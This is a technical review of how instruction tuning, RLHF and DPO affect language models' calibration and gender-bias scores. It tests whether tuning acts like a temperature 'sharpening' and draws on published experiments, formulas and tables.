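No human comparisons enter this step. A context-distilled model is roughly a base model that always continues a conversation with a good assistant.

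### Why the bias score grows as temperature falls

For the bias test, Bai and colleagues used 76 occupations and 12 pairs of gendered terms, such as "lady" and "gentleman". They first tried sentences like "The CEO was a", but the RLHF models were more than ten times less likely than the other models to continue with a gendered word, so noise would have dominated the scores. They therefore put the gendered term first, as in "For work, the lady is a", and recorded the probability of each occupation. The larger models of every type assigned the 76 occupations a combined probability of about 2–8%.

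The score for an occupation O is

B_O = (1/12) Σ ln [P(O | female term) / P(O | male term)],

where the sum runs over the 12 pairs. The overall bias score B is the average of |B_O| over the 76 occupations. If a model gives "nurse" 0.2% after every female term and 0.1% after every male one, the score for nurse is ln 2, or 0.69.

At temperature T, each probability becomes p^(1/T) divided by a sum S(T) over all possible tokens. For one pair of terms f and m, the log-ratio is then

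(1/T) · ln [P(O | f) / P(O | m)] − ln [S_f(T) / S_m(T)].

The first part grows exactly as 1/T. The second is the same for every occupation, and it is small if the model is about equally uncertain after both terms. If so, the whole score and its statistical error grow roughly as 1/T. A temperature of 0.6 multiplies the score by 1.67, so if "nurse" was twice as likely after a female term, it becomes 3.2 times as likely.

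Bai and colleagues offered this scaling as a rough heuristic explanation for the higher scores and larger errors of their RLHF models, whose output distributions had much lower entropy. They used the match at T ≈ 0.6 to check this explanation. The RLHF models' bias also appeared to grow with model size. Bai and colleagues attributed this to training the larger models for longer, which would have lowered those models' "effective temperature" further. If so, no single temperature could match all the sizes exactly.

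### One temperature for three evaluations

Kadavath and colleagues trained their RLHF models by the same recipe, starting from base models trained on 850 billion tokens of text rather than 400 billion. The RLHF models looked badly miscalibrated, but setting the temperature to T = 2.5 largely fixed their calibration curves on three different evaluations. Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and reported no numerical calibration errors for it.

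Sharpening predicts a shared temperature because γ is the same for every question. Suppose a calibrated base model gives its preferred answers 70% probability and is right 70% of the time. Sharpening with γ = 2.5 raises its confidence to 89% without changing which answers it prefers, so it is still right 70% of the time. Dividing the logits by 2.5 brings its confidence back to 70%. The same division works on a trivia test and a logic test, provided the base model was calibrated on both. There is no obvious reason why a reward for sounding sure would add the same amount of overconfidence in every subject, so under that explanation each evaluation would probably need its own temperature.

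However, three evaluations are few, and good calibration after the adjustment doesn't mean that it has restored the base model's answers. For example, if the base model answers 70 of 100 yes–no questions correctly, and tuning reverses ten of the right answers and ten of the wrong ones, the tuned model also gets 70 right. A temperature that lowers its confidence to 70% then makes it perfectly calibrated, even though strict sharpening could not have reversed those 20 answers. The difference would show up in a question-by-question comparison of the two models, but not in a calibration curve.

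Kadavath and colleagues argued that the miscalibration arose because reinforcement learning tends to collapse a model's predictions towards the behaviours that receive the most reward. They noted the similarity to the gender-bias result and warned that "more intensive RL training might distort calibration" in ways that adjusting the temperature could not correct.

### How strong the gender-bias match is

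The temperature match compares RLHF models with context-distilled ones, so it can't show how either differs from a plain base model. This is the right comparison for testing reinforcement learning, because that training started from the context-distilled models. Both kinds of model are also designed for conversation, so the prompt format is less likely to explain the gap. But the comparison would miss any narrowing caused by context distillation, because it would already be present in the starting models.

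B is also a single average per model, so matching it is a weak test, but Bai and colleagues had evidence on individual occupations. They plotted each occupation's RLHF score against its context-distilled score and found a very strong correlation. This counts against the explanation that B rose because the probabilities changed at random. Random changes would raise B, because it averages absolute values, but they would also weaken the correlation.

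Sharpening predicts more than a correlation. At T = 0.6, the points should lie near a line with slope 1.67, and if the second term of the formula is small, that line should pass close to the origin. The correlation can't test the intercept, because it would stay the same if 0.5 were added to every occupation's score, even though some occupations would move from one gender to the other. Bai and colleagues plotted the line on which both models would have equal scores, but they didn't report a fitted slope or intercept, and those two numbers would have made this a much better test.

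Bai and colleagues also checked the reward for bias, which few studies of amplified bias do. They gave the preference models (Anthropic's name for reward models) short dialogues about the same occupations and compared the scores of paired terms, such as "mother" and "father". Scores varied at least as much among terms for the same gender as between genders, and they concluded that the preference models had no substantial gender bias. This is the best reason to read the match as sharpening, since a neutral reward can't push the model toward either gender.

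There are two reasons for caution. The comparison pooled the occupations, so a slightly higher reward for female nurses and male mechanics might have gone unnoticed. The KL penalty's coefficient was also only 0.001, so at the optimum of the RLHF objective, a reward difference of 0.001 would shift the log-odds by 1. Bai and colleagues thought the penalty had very little influence during most of training, so the models were probably far from that optimum. The effect of a small reward difference would then have depended on how long training lasted.

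The two temperatures also imply different values of γ. The starting models at T = 0.6 behave as if γ were 1.67, whereas a correction of T = 2.5 implies γ = 2.5. The first turns a 60–40 lean into 66–34 and the second into 73–27. The values need not match, because the teams used different base models and different starting points for the comparison, and one studied occupation words while the other studied answers to test questions. Context distillation could account for the gap if it had sharpened the distribution by a factor of 1.5, but that factor is calculated from the gap, not measured. A stricter test would check whether the temperature that fits one RLHF model's calibration also fits its gender bias.

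### When the measure assumes the answer

Some measures of bias rise whenever a distribution narrows. OpenAI used one on InstructGPT, the family of GPT-3 models that it tuned with SFT and RLHF. The Winogender test set contains pairs of sentences that differ in one pronoun, such as a mechanic telling a customer that "he" or "she" has finished the repair. OpenAI rescaled each pair's probabilities to sum to 1 and computed the entropy. An entropy of 1 bit meant no preference, and anything lower counted as bias.

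Entropy is the same whichever option the model favours, so the score doesn't show whether the model follows the stereotype. Sharpening lowers the entropy of every pair that isn't exactly 50–50, so a sharpened model almost automatically scores as more biased.

In the largest models, with 175 billion parameters, the average entropy was 0.74 bits for GPT-3, 0.50 after SFT, 0.62 after reinforcement learning, and 0.74 after reinforcement learning that mixed in ordinary pretraining text. Lower entropy counts as more bias on this measure, so the SFT model, which was trained only to imitate examples, scored as the most biased of the four. Asking the last version for a polite and unbiased completion also raised its bias score, lowering its entropy from 0.74 to 0.70, and from 0.41 to 0.24 on a second set of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs. OpenAI found no clear pattern in the results and suggested that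 the models had become more certain of their choices, whether or not those choices were stereotyped.

Bai and colleagues' score has a milder form of the same problem, since it also rises under nearly any sharpening. A measure based on correlation barely changes under sharpening. Suppose women hold 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the jobs in five occupations, and a base model gives "she" the probabilities in the first row below.

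| | Base model | Sharpened, γ = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "she" | 30, 40, 50, 60, 70% | 11, 27, 50, 73, 89% |
| Average entropy | 0.94 bits | 0.73 bits |
| Average size of the log-odds | 0.50 | 1.25 |
| Correlation with women's share of jobs | 1.00 | 0.997 |

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (2023), in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, used this kind of correlation on Winogender sentences. For 60 occupations, they compared a model's probability of a female pronoun with the share of women in US employment statistics. They tested Anthropic models at many points between 50 and 1,000 steps of RLHF. With prompts that didn't mention bias, the correlation was about 0.6 after 50 steps, and further training had no clear effect at any model size. Ganguli and colleagues suspected the task was too easy for more training to matter. Based on the table, it may also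 be that this measure would barely move even if RLHF had sharpened the models a lot.

The distributions did narrow, and longer training tended to put all the probability on either male or female pronouns. In one condition, the prompt told the 175B model to avoid stereotypes and to reason before answering. After 50 training steps, the model mostly chose neutral pronouns and split the rest about evenly between male and female. After 300 steps, it gave almost no probability to female pronouns for any occupation. Either strong sharpening of a slight male lead or a reward shift towards male pronouns could explain this change.

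Their law-school admissions test is stronger evidence that RLHF did more than sharpen the model's answers. They asked the model whether to admit a student to a class and changed only the student's race. With an instruction to ignore race and gender, the 175B model was 15 percentage points less likely to say yes to Black students after 50 steps of RLHF, and 10 points more likely after 1,000. Sharpening a yes–no answer doesn't change which of two prompts is more likely to get a yes, so it can't reverse the gap for any one student. The average over many students could still change sign if the gap ran in different directions for different students, but a swing of 25 points is hard to explain that way and easy to explain by a learned preference for following the instruction.

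Stereotyped answers on BBQ, a set of questions about social groups, also became less common with more RLHF. Many of these questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the right answer is "can't be determined". Sharpening can help only if the model already favors that answer. RLHF at Anthropic could therefore change judgments in ways that no temperature reproduces, at least on subjects where raters probably cared about the answer. Its effect on the links between gender and occupation may have matched a change in temperature because those links barely affected the reward.

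### Later attempts to match by temperature

No later study seems to have repeated the match on a bias score. The closest in subject, *SPAGBias* (2026), tested which places chat models associate with men and women, and found that temperature made little difference for most of the models. It compared each tuned model with itself, so it does not show what tuning had changed.

The most similar method comes from a study of calibration. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the temperature that brings a tuned model's probabilities closest to its base model's. Fitting the temperature on all questions made the tuned models underconfident, and they traced this to questions on which the two models preferred different answers. If the base model gives "yes" a probability of 30% and the tuned model gives it 80%, no positive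 temperature can bring the tuned model's probability below 50%. The best fit is an infinite temperature, so every such question pushes the fitted temperature up.

Luo and colleagues therefore used only the questions on which both models agreed. For Gemma-3-12B-Instruct, this cut the average ECE on MMLU from 23.7% to 8.6%, slightly lower than the 9.8% from a temperature fitted to the correct answers. The method corrects calibration well, but it excludes the cases that contradict sharpening. It also fitted a separate temperature for each of the 57 MMLU subjects, so the result is only weak evidence about whether a single temperature would work for all of them.

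Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, predicted a separate temperature for each token, reasoning that RLHF shifts calibration by varying amounts. This improved calibration by 10–50% over earlier methods on three benchmarks. Gains of this size suggest that a single γ describes later RLHF models poorly, although a more flexible method should fit somewhat better anyway.

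Some newer models favor one answer too strongly for a temperature of 2.5 to correct. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to draw answers at random with stated probabilities. The logits of its two most likely answers differed by 3.75 to more than 16 nats. Turning a gap of 14 nats into a 70–30 split takes a temperature of about 17, and at T = 2.5 the top answer would still get 99.6%. The 70–30 target came from the prompt, not from a base model, so this result doesn't test sharpening. But we can't assume that the mild, uniform correction that worked on Anthropic's 2022 models will work on their successors.

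## GPT-4's calibration curves and later tests of answer probabilities

The best-known evidence that tuning harms calibration is a pair of reliability diagrams in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.007 for the pretrained GPT-4 and 0.074 for the post-trained model. Unlike Anthropic's gender-bias test, this comparison includes a true base model. But it doesn't identify the cause, because a reward for correct answers would change the curve in almost the same way as sharpening. Later experiments on open models also give conflicting results about which training stage harms calibration.

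### The two diagrams

For each four-option MMLU question, OpenAI took the probabilities the model gave to A, B, C and D, so each question supplied four data points. The pretrained model's bins lay almost on the diagonal. After post-training, the bins between about 60% and 90% fell well below the diagonal, while those between 10% and 40% stayed much closer to it.

Counting all four options gives a smaller ECE than counting only the model's chosen answers. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 97% and the other three options 1% each. If the chosen answer is right 85% of the time and each of the others 5%, the gap is 12 points for the chosen answer and 4 points for each of the others. Averaging over all four options gives an ECE of 0.06, while the chosen answers alone give 0.12. GPT-4's 0.074 may therefore correspond to about 0.15 in studies that score only chosen answers.

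A model that was right on 85% of the questions and completely certain every time would have an ECE of 0.075 on OpenAI's measure. The pretrained GPT-4 scored 86.4% on all of MMLU, so the post-trained model may have been close to certain on most questions. This comparison is rough because OpenAI gave neither the accuracy on the subset nor the weighting of the bins. If it holds, we can't infer the size of γ from the ECE, because a γ of 10 and a γ of 50 give almost the same score once a model is close to certain.

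Sharpening can produce the difference between the low and high bins when there are four options. Suppose a calibrated base model gives the options 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%. Sharpening with γ = 2.5 turns these into 59%, 29%, 10% and 2%. The option at 59% is right only 40% of the time, which puts it far below the diagonal, while the option at 29% is right 30% of the time and falls almost exactly on it. With only two plausible options, the low bins would move too, so the shape of the curve depends on how many options the base model gave substantial probability.

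### Equal exam scores

OpenAI also gave both models the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, including the LSAT and many Advanced Placement (AP) tests. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. Sharpening would be a simple explanation for why confidence rose while accuracy barely changed, since it leaves the top answer unchanged.

Two models can have equal average scores and still give different answers. The score on AP Chemistry rose from 58% to 72%, the score on AP Microeconomics fell from 90% to 77%, and the average change per exam was between 5 and 6 points, up or down. Some of this is surely chance, since the exams are short and both models wrote an explanation, sampled at temperature 0.3, before choosing a letter. That procedure also makes the exams a poor match for the diagrams, which used letter probabilities on different questions.

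GPT-4's result on TruthfulQA, a test of popular misconceptions, is harder to explain by sharpening alone. The base model did only slightly better than GPT-3.5, but after RLHF it did much better. If the base model assigns the highest probability to "you can't teach an old dog new tricks", raising its probabilities to a power only makes that answer more likely. The improvement requires a δ that favours true answers over familiar ones. OpenAI hadn't checked whether the RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the gain may overstate how much RLHF improves truthfulness in general. Even so, memorized answers would also be a shift rather than sharpening.

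### A reward for being right

Training that gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one can also make a calibrated model overconfident without changing its accuracy.

Take all the two-option questions on which a calibrated base model gives A a probability p. A is right on a share p of them, so answering A earns an average reward of p and answering B earns 1 − p. If the model has no other way to tell these questions apart, the best policy under the RLHF objective has

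tuned log-odds = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (2p − 1)/β.

The added term is zero at 50% and always has the same sign as the base log-odds, so the model's preferred answer never changes. With β = 1/3, the result is very close to sharpening with γ = 2.5:

| Base model | Sharpened, γ = 2.5 | Rewarded for correctness, β = 1/3 | γ implied by the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73% | 73% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 89% | 89% | 2.4 |
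| 90% | 99.6% | 99.0% | 2.1 |
| 99% | 99.999% | 99.95% | 1.6 |

The two accounts imply different log-odds only where the base model was already confident. A ten-bin reliability diagram would put both tuned models in the top bin there, so OpenAI's figure could not distinguish between the accounts.

The distinction matters a lot for judgment biases. A reward for correctness strengthens the base model's leaning because that leaning is evidence about the right answer. A moral dilemma has no right answer to reward, so this mechanism gives no direct reason for a leaning to grow, whereas strict sharpening would strengthen it anyway. It seems fairly plausible that a network which learns to be decisive about chemistry may become decisive about everything, but calibration on MMLU doesn't test that generalization.

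OpenAI disclosed too little to identify which mechanism caused the calibration gap. It withheld the model's size, architecture, training compute, dataset construction and training method, apart from saying that it used RLHF. It published no curve for an intermediate model and didn't state which MMLU questions it used or whether it gave both models the same prompt. The gap therefore reflects everything OpenAI did between pretraining and release, which may include SFT and a chat template.

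### Damage during instruction tuning

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, measured calibration separately at different training stages, using LLaMA-7B, an open base model from Meta. They ran SFT for three passes over either Alpaca, an instruction dataset that a GPT model generated from 175 seed tasks, or OpenAssistant, an instruction dataset written by volunteers. They then tested calibration on ordinary text, the names of people and things in Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU.

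SFT generally made calibration worse on all three, and more passes made it worse still, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca did the most harm. The OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than LLaMA on MMLU after one pass, but its calibration deteriorated quickly after that. Zhu and colleagues suspect that Alpaca did more harm because its responses are less diverse, clustering tightly by topic and form.

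The pattern looks like overfitting. Once a model reproduces its training examples, the SFT loss can keep falling only if the model becomes more certain of them, and it apparently becomes more certain of other text too. A γ above 1 might describe the result, but SFT doesn't compare responses, so raters' tastes or a reward model can't have caused it.

They then applied RLHF to the Alpaca model, and its calibration got no worse over three further passes. The experiment is good evidence that SFT can cause overconfidence, but weak evidence that full-scale RLHF doesn't. The starting model was already the worst calibrated of those they trained, so it had less room to get worse. They also ran RLHF with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. SFT with LoRA had done very little damage to calibration, with ECE often changing by around 0.001 per pass, so LoRA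 could have protected the model during RLHF as well. The preferences also came from GPT-4's rankings of model responses, not from people.

### Whether one temperature is enough

If a single γ applies, one temperature should correct calibration everywhere, as T = 2.5 largely did on three evaluations of Anthropic's 2022 models. Two studies from 2024 fitted temperatures to later chat models, but neither measured a base model.

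Xie and colleagues compared their token-by-token temperatures with a single temperature. On MMLU, the single temperature lowered the ECE of Llama-2-7B-Chat only from 0.298 to 0.270, while token-by-token temperatures lowered it to 0.125. For Qwen-7B-Chat, the ECE was 0.141 with no correction, 0.093 with a single temperature and 0.050 with token-by-token temperatures. On TriviaQA, however, a single temperature worked nearly as well for Llama-2-13B-Chat, lowering the ECE from 0.150 to 0.065, compared with 0.061 for token-by-token temperatures.

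These results are weaker evidence against a single γ than they appear. Xie and colleagues fitted the single temperature to ordinary instruction responses, in which few tokens carry an answer, so it mostly reflects how predictable connecting words are. A temperature fitted to answer letters might have worked far better. The varying temperature also had an advantage unrelated to undoing tuning. Its training pushed the model towards equal probabilities whenever the model's prediction was wrong, so it could learn to recognize likely errors. With two other training losses, the varying temperature's ECE on MMLU was 0.149 and 0.226.

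Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, looked at opinions instead of facts. They asked chat models to answer survey questions as a given group would, such as Democrats or people in Japan, and compared the probabilities the models gave the answer letters with the group's real answers. Temperature scaling cut the ECE from 0.28 to 0.07 for GPT-4 and from 0.20 to 0.06 for GPT-3.5, but only from 0.13 to 0.11 for Llama 3 70B Instruct.

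The results suggest that GPT-4's distributions were mainly too sharp. They aren't strong evidence that Llama had no γ and that its distributions were instead wrong in other ways, such as favouring the wrong answers, because something seems off about the Llama fit. Meister and colleagues chose each temperature to minimize the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. A very high temperature gives every option equal probability, which produced an average distance of 0.363, yet Llama's supposedly best temperature produced 0.469. On the international survey questions, the correction increased the distance from 0.455 to 0.491, though leaving the temperature at 1 would have kept it at 0.455. They may have searched a narrow range of temperatures or fitted them to different questions.

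GPT-4's result is not strong evidence for a single γ either, because Meister and colleagues fitted a new temperature for each dataset and each way of describing the group. They also fitted it to human opinion, so a base model that made overconfident predictions of Democrats' opinions would need a high temperature even before any tuning.

They also found that the percentages GPT-4 wrote out as text were closer to the real answers (a distance of 0.229) than its letter probabilities were (0.550). The model could describe disagreement that its letter probabilities didn't show, so low entropy over answer letters doesn't mean that tuning has erased the alternatives.

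### Three ways of training one Qwen model

*Know When You're Wrong* provides the most controlled comparison of training methods. Each method uses 5,000 training examples from each of seven tasks and runs for 1,600 steps. For classification tasks, confidence is the probability of the chosen label. For mathematics and trivia, the model answers and is then asked "Is this answer correct?", and its confidence is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No".

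| Qwen3-4B version | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 |
| After reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 |

Even reinforcement learning and DPO left the model slightly better calibrated than it was at the start. The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, had already gone through reinforcement learning as its last training step. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can undo overconfidence, while more reinforcement learning or DPO on the same examples mostly doesn't.

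This seems to contradict Zhu and colleagues, who attributed the harm to calibration to SFT. The training data probably explains the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on something else. The Qwen model was trained on correct labels for the same seven tasks it was tested on, plus examples in which it judged its own right and wrong answers. A model trained on such data learns how often each kind of answer is right. SFT can improve or harm calibration, depending on the dataset.

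The individual bins provide better evidence about γ than the averages do. Here are five of the ten equal-sized bins for TriviaQA without supporting documents, ordered by confidence. Each cell gives the share of correct answers, followed by the average probability of "Yes".

| Group | Starting model | SFT | Reinforcement learning | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24%, 0.23 | 15%, 0.23 | 17%, 0.00 | 18%, 0.00 |
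| 4 | 34%, 0.98 | 23%, 0.31 | 30%, 0.00 | 27%, 0.00 |
| 5 | 45%, 1.00 | 44%, 0.46 | 44%, 0.01 | 42%, 0.29 |
| 6 | 59%, 1.00 | 64%, 0.64 | 67%, 0.96 | 62%, 1.00 |
| 7 | 74%, 1.00 | 81%, 0.78 | 79%, 1.00 | 88%, 1.00 |

The starting model was 98% sure of answers that were right only 34% of the time. Sharpening a calibrated distribution can't explain this, because it would push 34% down rather than up past 50%. Unless the base model was badly calibrated, the starting model must have had a shift towards "Yes" as well as a steep slope. After reinforcement learning and DPO, confidence jumped from near 0 to near 1 close to 50% accuracy. Sharpening would put the jump there, but so would a reward for correct self-assessment, which the reinforcement learning used.

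The DPO pairs were unusual, and they happen to make the connection exact. Ordinary DPO data contains responses that people preferred. Here the chosen response was the correct label and the rejected one was a wrong label drawn at random. Among questions that look alike to the model, the odds that A is the chosen label over B are then simply the odds that A is right. The best possible DPO model adds these log-odds, divided by β, to its starting log-odds:

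tuned log-odds = starting log-odds + (1/β) × log-odds of being right.

If the starting model is calibrated, this is sharpening in the strict sense, with γ = 1 + 1/β. The experiment used β = 0.05, which gives a γ of 21 and would turn 60% into 99.98%. If the starting model has a shift of its own, the second term mostly outweighs it, which fits the jump near 50%. Real training stops short of this optimum, so 21 isn't an estimate for the Qwen model. The result still shows that preference training can produce a perfect sharpening pattern when nobody prefers likely text, entirely because the labels agree with the base model on average.

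The rejected response to the mathematics and trivia questions themselves, as opposed to the self-assessments, was an empty string. Such pairs train a model to write something instead of nothing, but they contain no information about which answers people or programs rate higher. The DPO results are therefore weak evidence about training with DPO on human preferences.

The same paper also measured an off-the-shelf chat model, GLM-4 9B, whose results fit the usual account poorly. Its ECE was only 0.016 to 0.037 on three of the four classification tasks, but 0.315 when it judged its own trivia answers. If the base model was also calibrated on those three tasks, a single γ well above 1 would have left GLM-4 less well calibrated on them than it was. The effect of tuning on GLM-4's confidence depended on the kind of question.

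### Rewards for sounding sure

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) proposes a different cause. It argues that reward models give higher scores to responses that state high confidence, whether or not the answer is right, so RLHF teaches the model to state high confidence. The experiments compared SFT versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with the same models after further training with ordinary RLHF or one of two modified forms. One modification changes how the reward model learns to treat confidence scores, and the other adjusts the reward during reinforcement learning.

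In the earlier equation, this is a δ towards confident statements. Suppose a model says it is certain in 40% of its answers, and the reward for saying so adds 1 to the log-odds. The share then rises to 64%, for right and wrong answers alike. The base model's leaning on the question itself needn't change.

This account is a good explanation for overconfidence in what a model writes, but it doesn't directly explain GPT-4's diagrams. The answer options there were letters, and no letter sounds more confident than another. A reward for a confident tone would favour "The answer is B" over "It may be B", but it would favour "The answer is C" just as much, so it wouldn't change the odds between the letters. To explain the diagrams, one would also have to assume that training on confident wording makes the letter probabilities more extreme.

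The account fits the Qwen starting model better. When a model judges its own answer, "Yes" is the confident reply, so a reward for confidence would produce the shift towards "Yes" in the trivia results. This is only a possible explanation, because *Know When You're Wrong* didn't examine the reward behind that model. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a related finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user. For that difference to appear, either the shift must depend on who supplied the answer or the base model must already have treated the two cases differently.

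Scoring rules could add to the effect even without a reward for tone. Kalai and others, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, argue that most benchmarks give zero both for "I don't know" and for a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know". Reinforcement learning on the same rule would favour answering over abstaining, but it would still favour the likelier answer over a less likely one.

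### Calibration in current model reports

OpenAI's two diagrams are still unusual among developers' reports on finished models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in nine recent releases, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3, Qwen3, Gemma 3 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS. They name the GPT-4 report as the notable earlier exception, but they call their review an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases.

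Outside researchers have filled only part of the gap. Zhu and colleagues compared a pretrained model with its tuned versions, as OpenAI did. Xie and colleagues measured finished chat models, as did Meister and colleagues. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* compared the stated confidence of SFT models before and after RLHF. Estimating γ would require the answer probabilities of a base model and its tuned version on the same questions, with the same prompt. This experiment would take little work for models whose base version is public, since most multiple-choice benchmarks include the correct answers and the model supplies the probabilities. Only the developer can run it on closed models.

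## Calibration measured on the meaning of answers

Letter probabilities measure confidence only when the prompt lists the answers. A model asked for the capital of France may write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris", and no single token probability gives its confidence in Paris. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, therefore measured calibration on the meaning of whole answers. Base models were well calibrated, while many tuned models were overconfident. But base models lost their calibration when they reasoned before answering, so preference tuning can't be the only cause of miscalibration.

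### From fifty answers to one confidence

The prompt contains five worked examples followed by a question, and the model writes 50 answers to the question at a temperature of 1. Simple text matching or a second language model reduces each answer to its core, such as a name or a number. For trivia, the second model also groups answers that mean the same thing. The largest group is the first model's prediction, and its share of the 50 answers is that model's semantic confidence. If 35 answers mean Paris, 10 mean Rome and 5 mean Berlin, the model predicts Paris with 70% confidence. A semantically calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where its confidence is 70%.

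The score is the same whether the 35 Paris answers use one phrasing or twenty, so it doesn't change if tuning has only reduced a model's variety in wording. This makes the score a better test of judgments than token entropy.

Fifty samples give a somewhat rough estimate of an answer's probability, though. If two answers are equally likely, the larger group will contain about 28 of the 50 on average, so a perfectly calibrated model looks slightly overconfident. If all 50 answers are identical, the true probability could be 95% or 99.99%. That uncertainty matters little for a calibration curve but a lot for estimating γ.

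### Why predicting tokens should calibrate answers

Base models are pretrained to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why they should be calibrated on the meaning of their answers. Nakkiran and colleagues propose that a miscalibrated model would be easy to improve, and that pretraining would already have made the improvement.

Suppose a base model is right on only 60% of the questions where its confidence is 70%. On those questions, it could multiply the probability of every response in the largest group by 0.64 and rescale. Its confidence would drop to 60%, and its average loss would fall by about 0.023 nats per answer. Pretraining minimizes this loss, so it should already have made such a simple correction.

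The argument has three links, and only one has a full proof.

- Calibration and loss: Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on its top answers exactly when no correction of this kind lowers its loss. If one nudges the log-probability of the top group, the loss changes at a rate equal to average confidence minus accuracy, which is zero only when the two match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) uses a similar derivative to argue that a base model which never made errors would have to be miscalibrated.

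- Loss and training: the next link is an assumption, that base models have already learned every correction that is easy for them to learn. An earlier theorem about minimizing loss over slightly larger networks gives it partial support, but nobody has proved it for actual pretraining.

- Answers and tokens: a correction to whole answers is easy to learn if the model "knows" which answers it is likely to give before it starts writing. Here the proof covers only whether a network could represent the correction, not whether training would find it.

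The last link needs some explanation, because a model can't adjust a whole answer at once. It has to change the probability of each token:

new p(token) ∝ p(token) × [1 + (m − 1) · g(token)].

Here m is the multiplier for the top group, 0.64 in the example, and g is the chance that the answer will fall in that group after the model writes the token. Suppose the first word is "Paris" 40% of the time, "The" 50% and "Rome" 10%, and that answers starting with "The" name Paris 60% of the time, so the total for Paris is 70%. The correction multiplies the probability of "Paris" by 0.64, "The" by 0.79 and "Rome" by 1. Rescaling then gives about 34%, 52% and 13%. Applying the same rule to the later words brings the total for Paris to 60%. To do this, the model needs information about both its overall confidence and how likely each first word is to lead to an answer in the top group.

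The argument covers any training that minimizes the same loss, including SFT, as long as the test questions resemble the training data. It doesn't cover RLHF, DPO or reinforcement learning on checkable answers.

### Base and tuned models compared

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two mathematics datasets, GSM8K (school-level word problems) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level problems), and two datasets of factual questions, TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics only, after chain-of-thought reasoning.

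Nearly all base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning, in either style. Models with a billion parameters or fewer did about as well as large ones, and more accurate models were no better calibrated. Earlier studies of multiple-choice questions had found that calibration improves with size.

These are the calibration errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2. The measure, SmoothECE, is a version of ECE that averages over neighbouring confidence levels instead of using fixed bins.

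| Answer style | 4B base | 4B tuned | 8B base | 8B tuned | 14B base | 14B tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | 0.018 | 0.941 | 0.017 | 0.947 | 0.030 | 0.951 |
| Full sentence | 0.017 | 0.490 | 0.031 | 0.507 | 0.024 | 0.504 |
| Reasoning first | 0.230 | 0.099 | 0.203 | 0.126 | 0.202 | 0.154 |

The errors near 0.95 look suspicious. An overconfident model's calibration error can't be much larger than its share of wrong answers, so these models must have been almost certain and almost always wrong. Qwen models often started reasoning even when the prompt asked for a single word. To filter out these responses, Nakkiran and colleagues discarded any with more than 15 characters before the first line break, but shorter fragments of reasoning may have remained and been counted as answers. The full-sentence results are probably more reliable, and they still show a very large gap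 between base and tuned models.

Tuned models also got prompts with their chat template and explicit formatting instructions, while base models got plain text. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) measured the effects of tuning and the chat template separately in six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. Tuning raised ECE by 13.1 percentage points, and the template added another 2.7. If the proportions are similar here, the template explains only a small part of the gap.

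Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *BaseCal*, also found that base models often stay calibrated when their tuned versions don't, and they used the base models to correct the tuned models' confidence. One method takes the base model's average probability for the tuned model's response as the confidence. The other trains a small projection from the tuned model's final-layer activations back to the base model's. The two methods cut ECE by an average of 43% relative to the best alternatives that needed no labelled answers. The projection's success suggests that tuned models still contain much of the information behind the base model's confidence. It doesn't favour sharpening over a reward shift, because a projection could undo either.

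### Separating SFT from preference tuning

Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral-7B as a base model, after SFT, and after SFT followed by DPO, which separates the effects of the training stages. The DPO model was badly miscalibrated, while the base and SFT models were better calibrated, so imitation training alone can't explain the miscalibration.

This is good evidence about one DPO run, but it doesn't show that SFT is generally harmless to calibration. Zhu and colleagues found that SFT on general instructions made LLaMA-7B overconfident, and more so with each pass. The loss-based theory is compatible with both results because it applies to loss on new text. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models are calibrated partly because developers stop training before that loss starts to rise. Repeated passes over a small dataset can keep lowering the training loss after loss on new text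 has begun to rise. SFT can improve calibration when the data is suitable, and *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* found that the benefits of SFT extended to data unlike the training set.

Nakkiran and colleagues wrote in their first abstract that "RL instruction-tuning" systematically breaks calibration. In the abstract of the 2026 conference version, they changed the term to "instruction-tuning procedures". The broader wording fits the evidence better, since the comparison of training stages tested DPO and not reinforcement learning.

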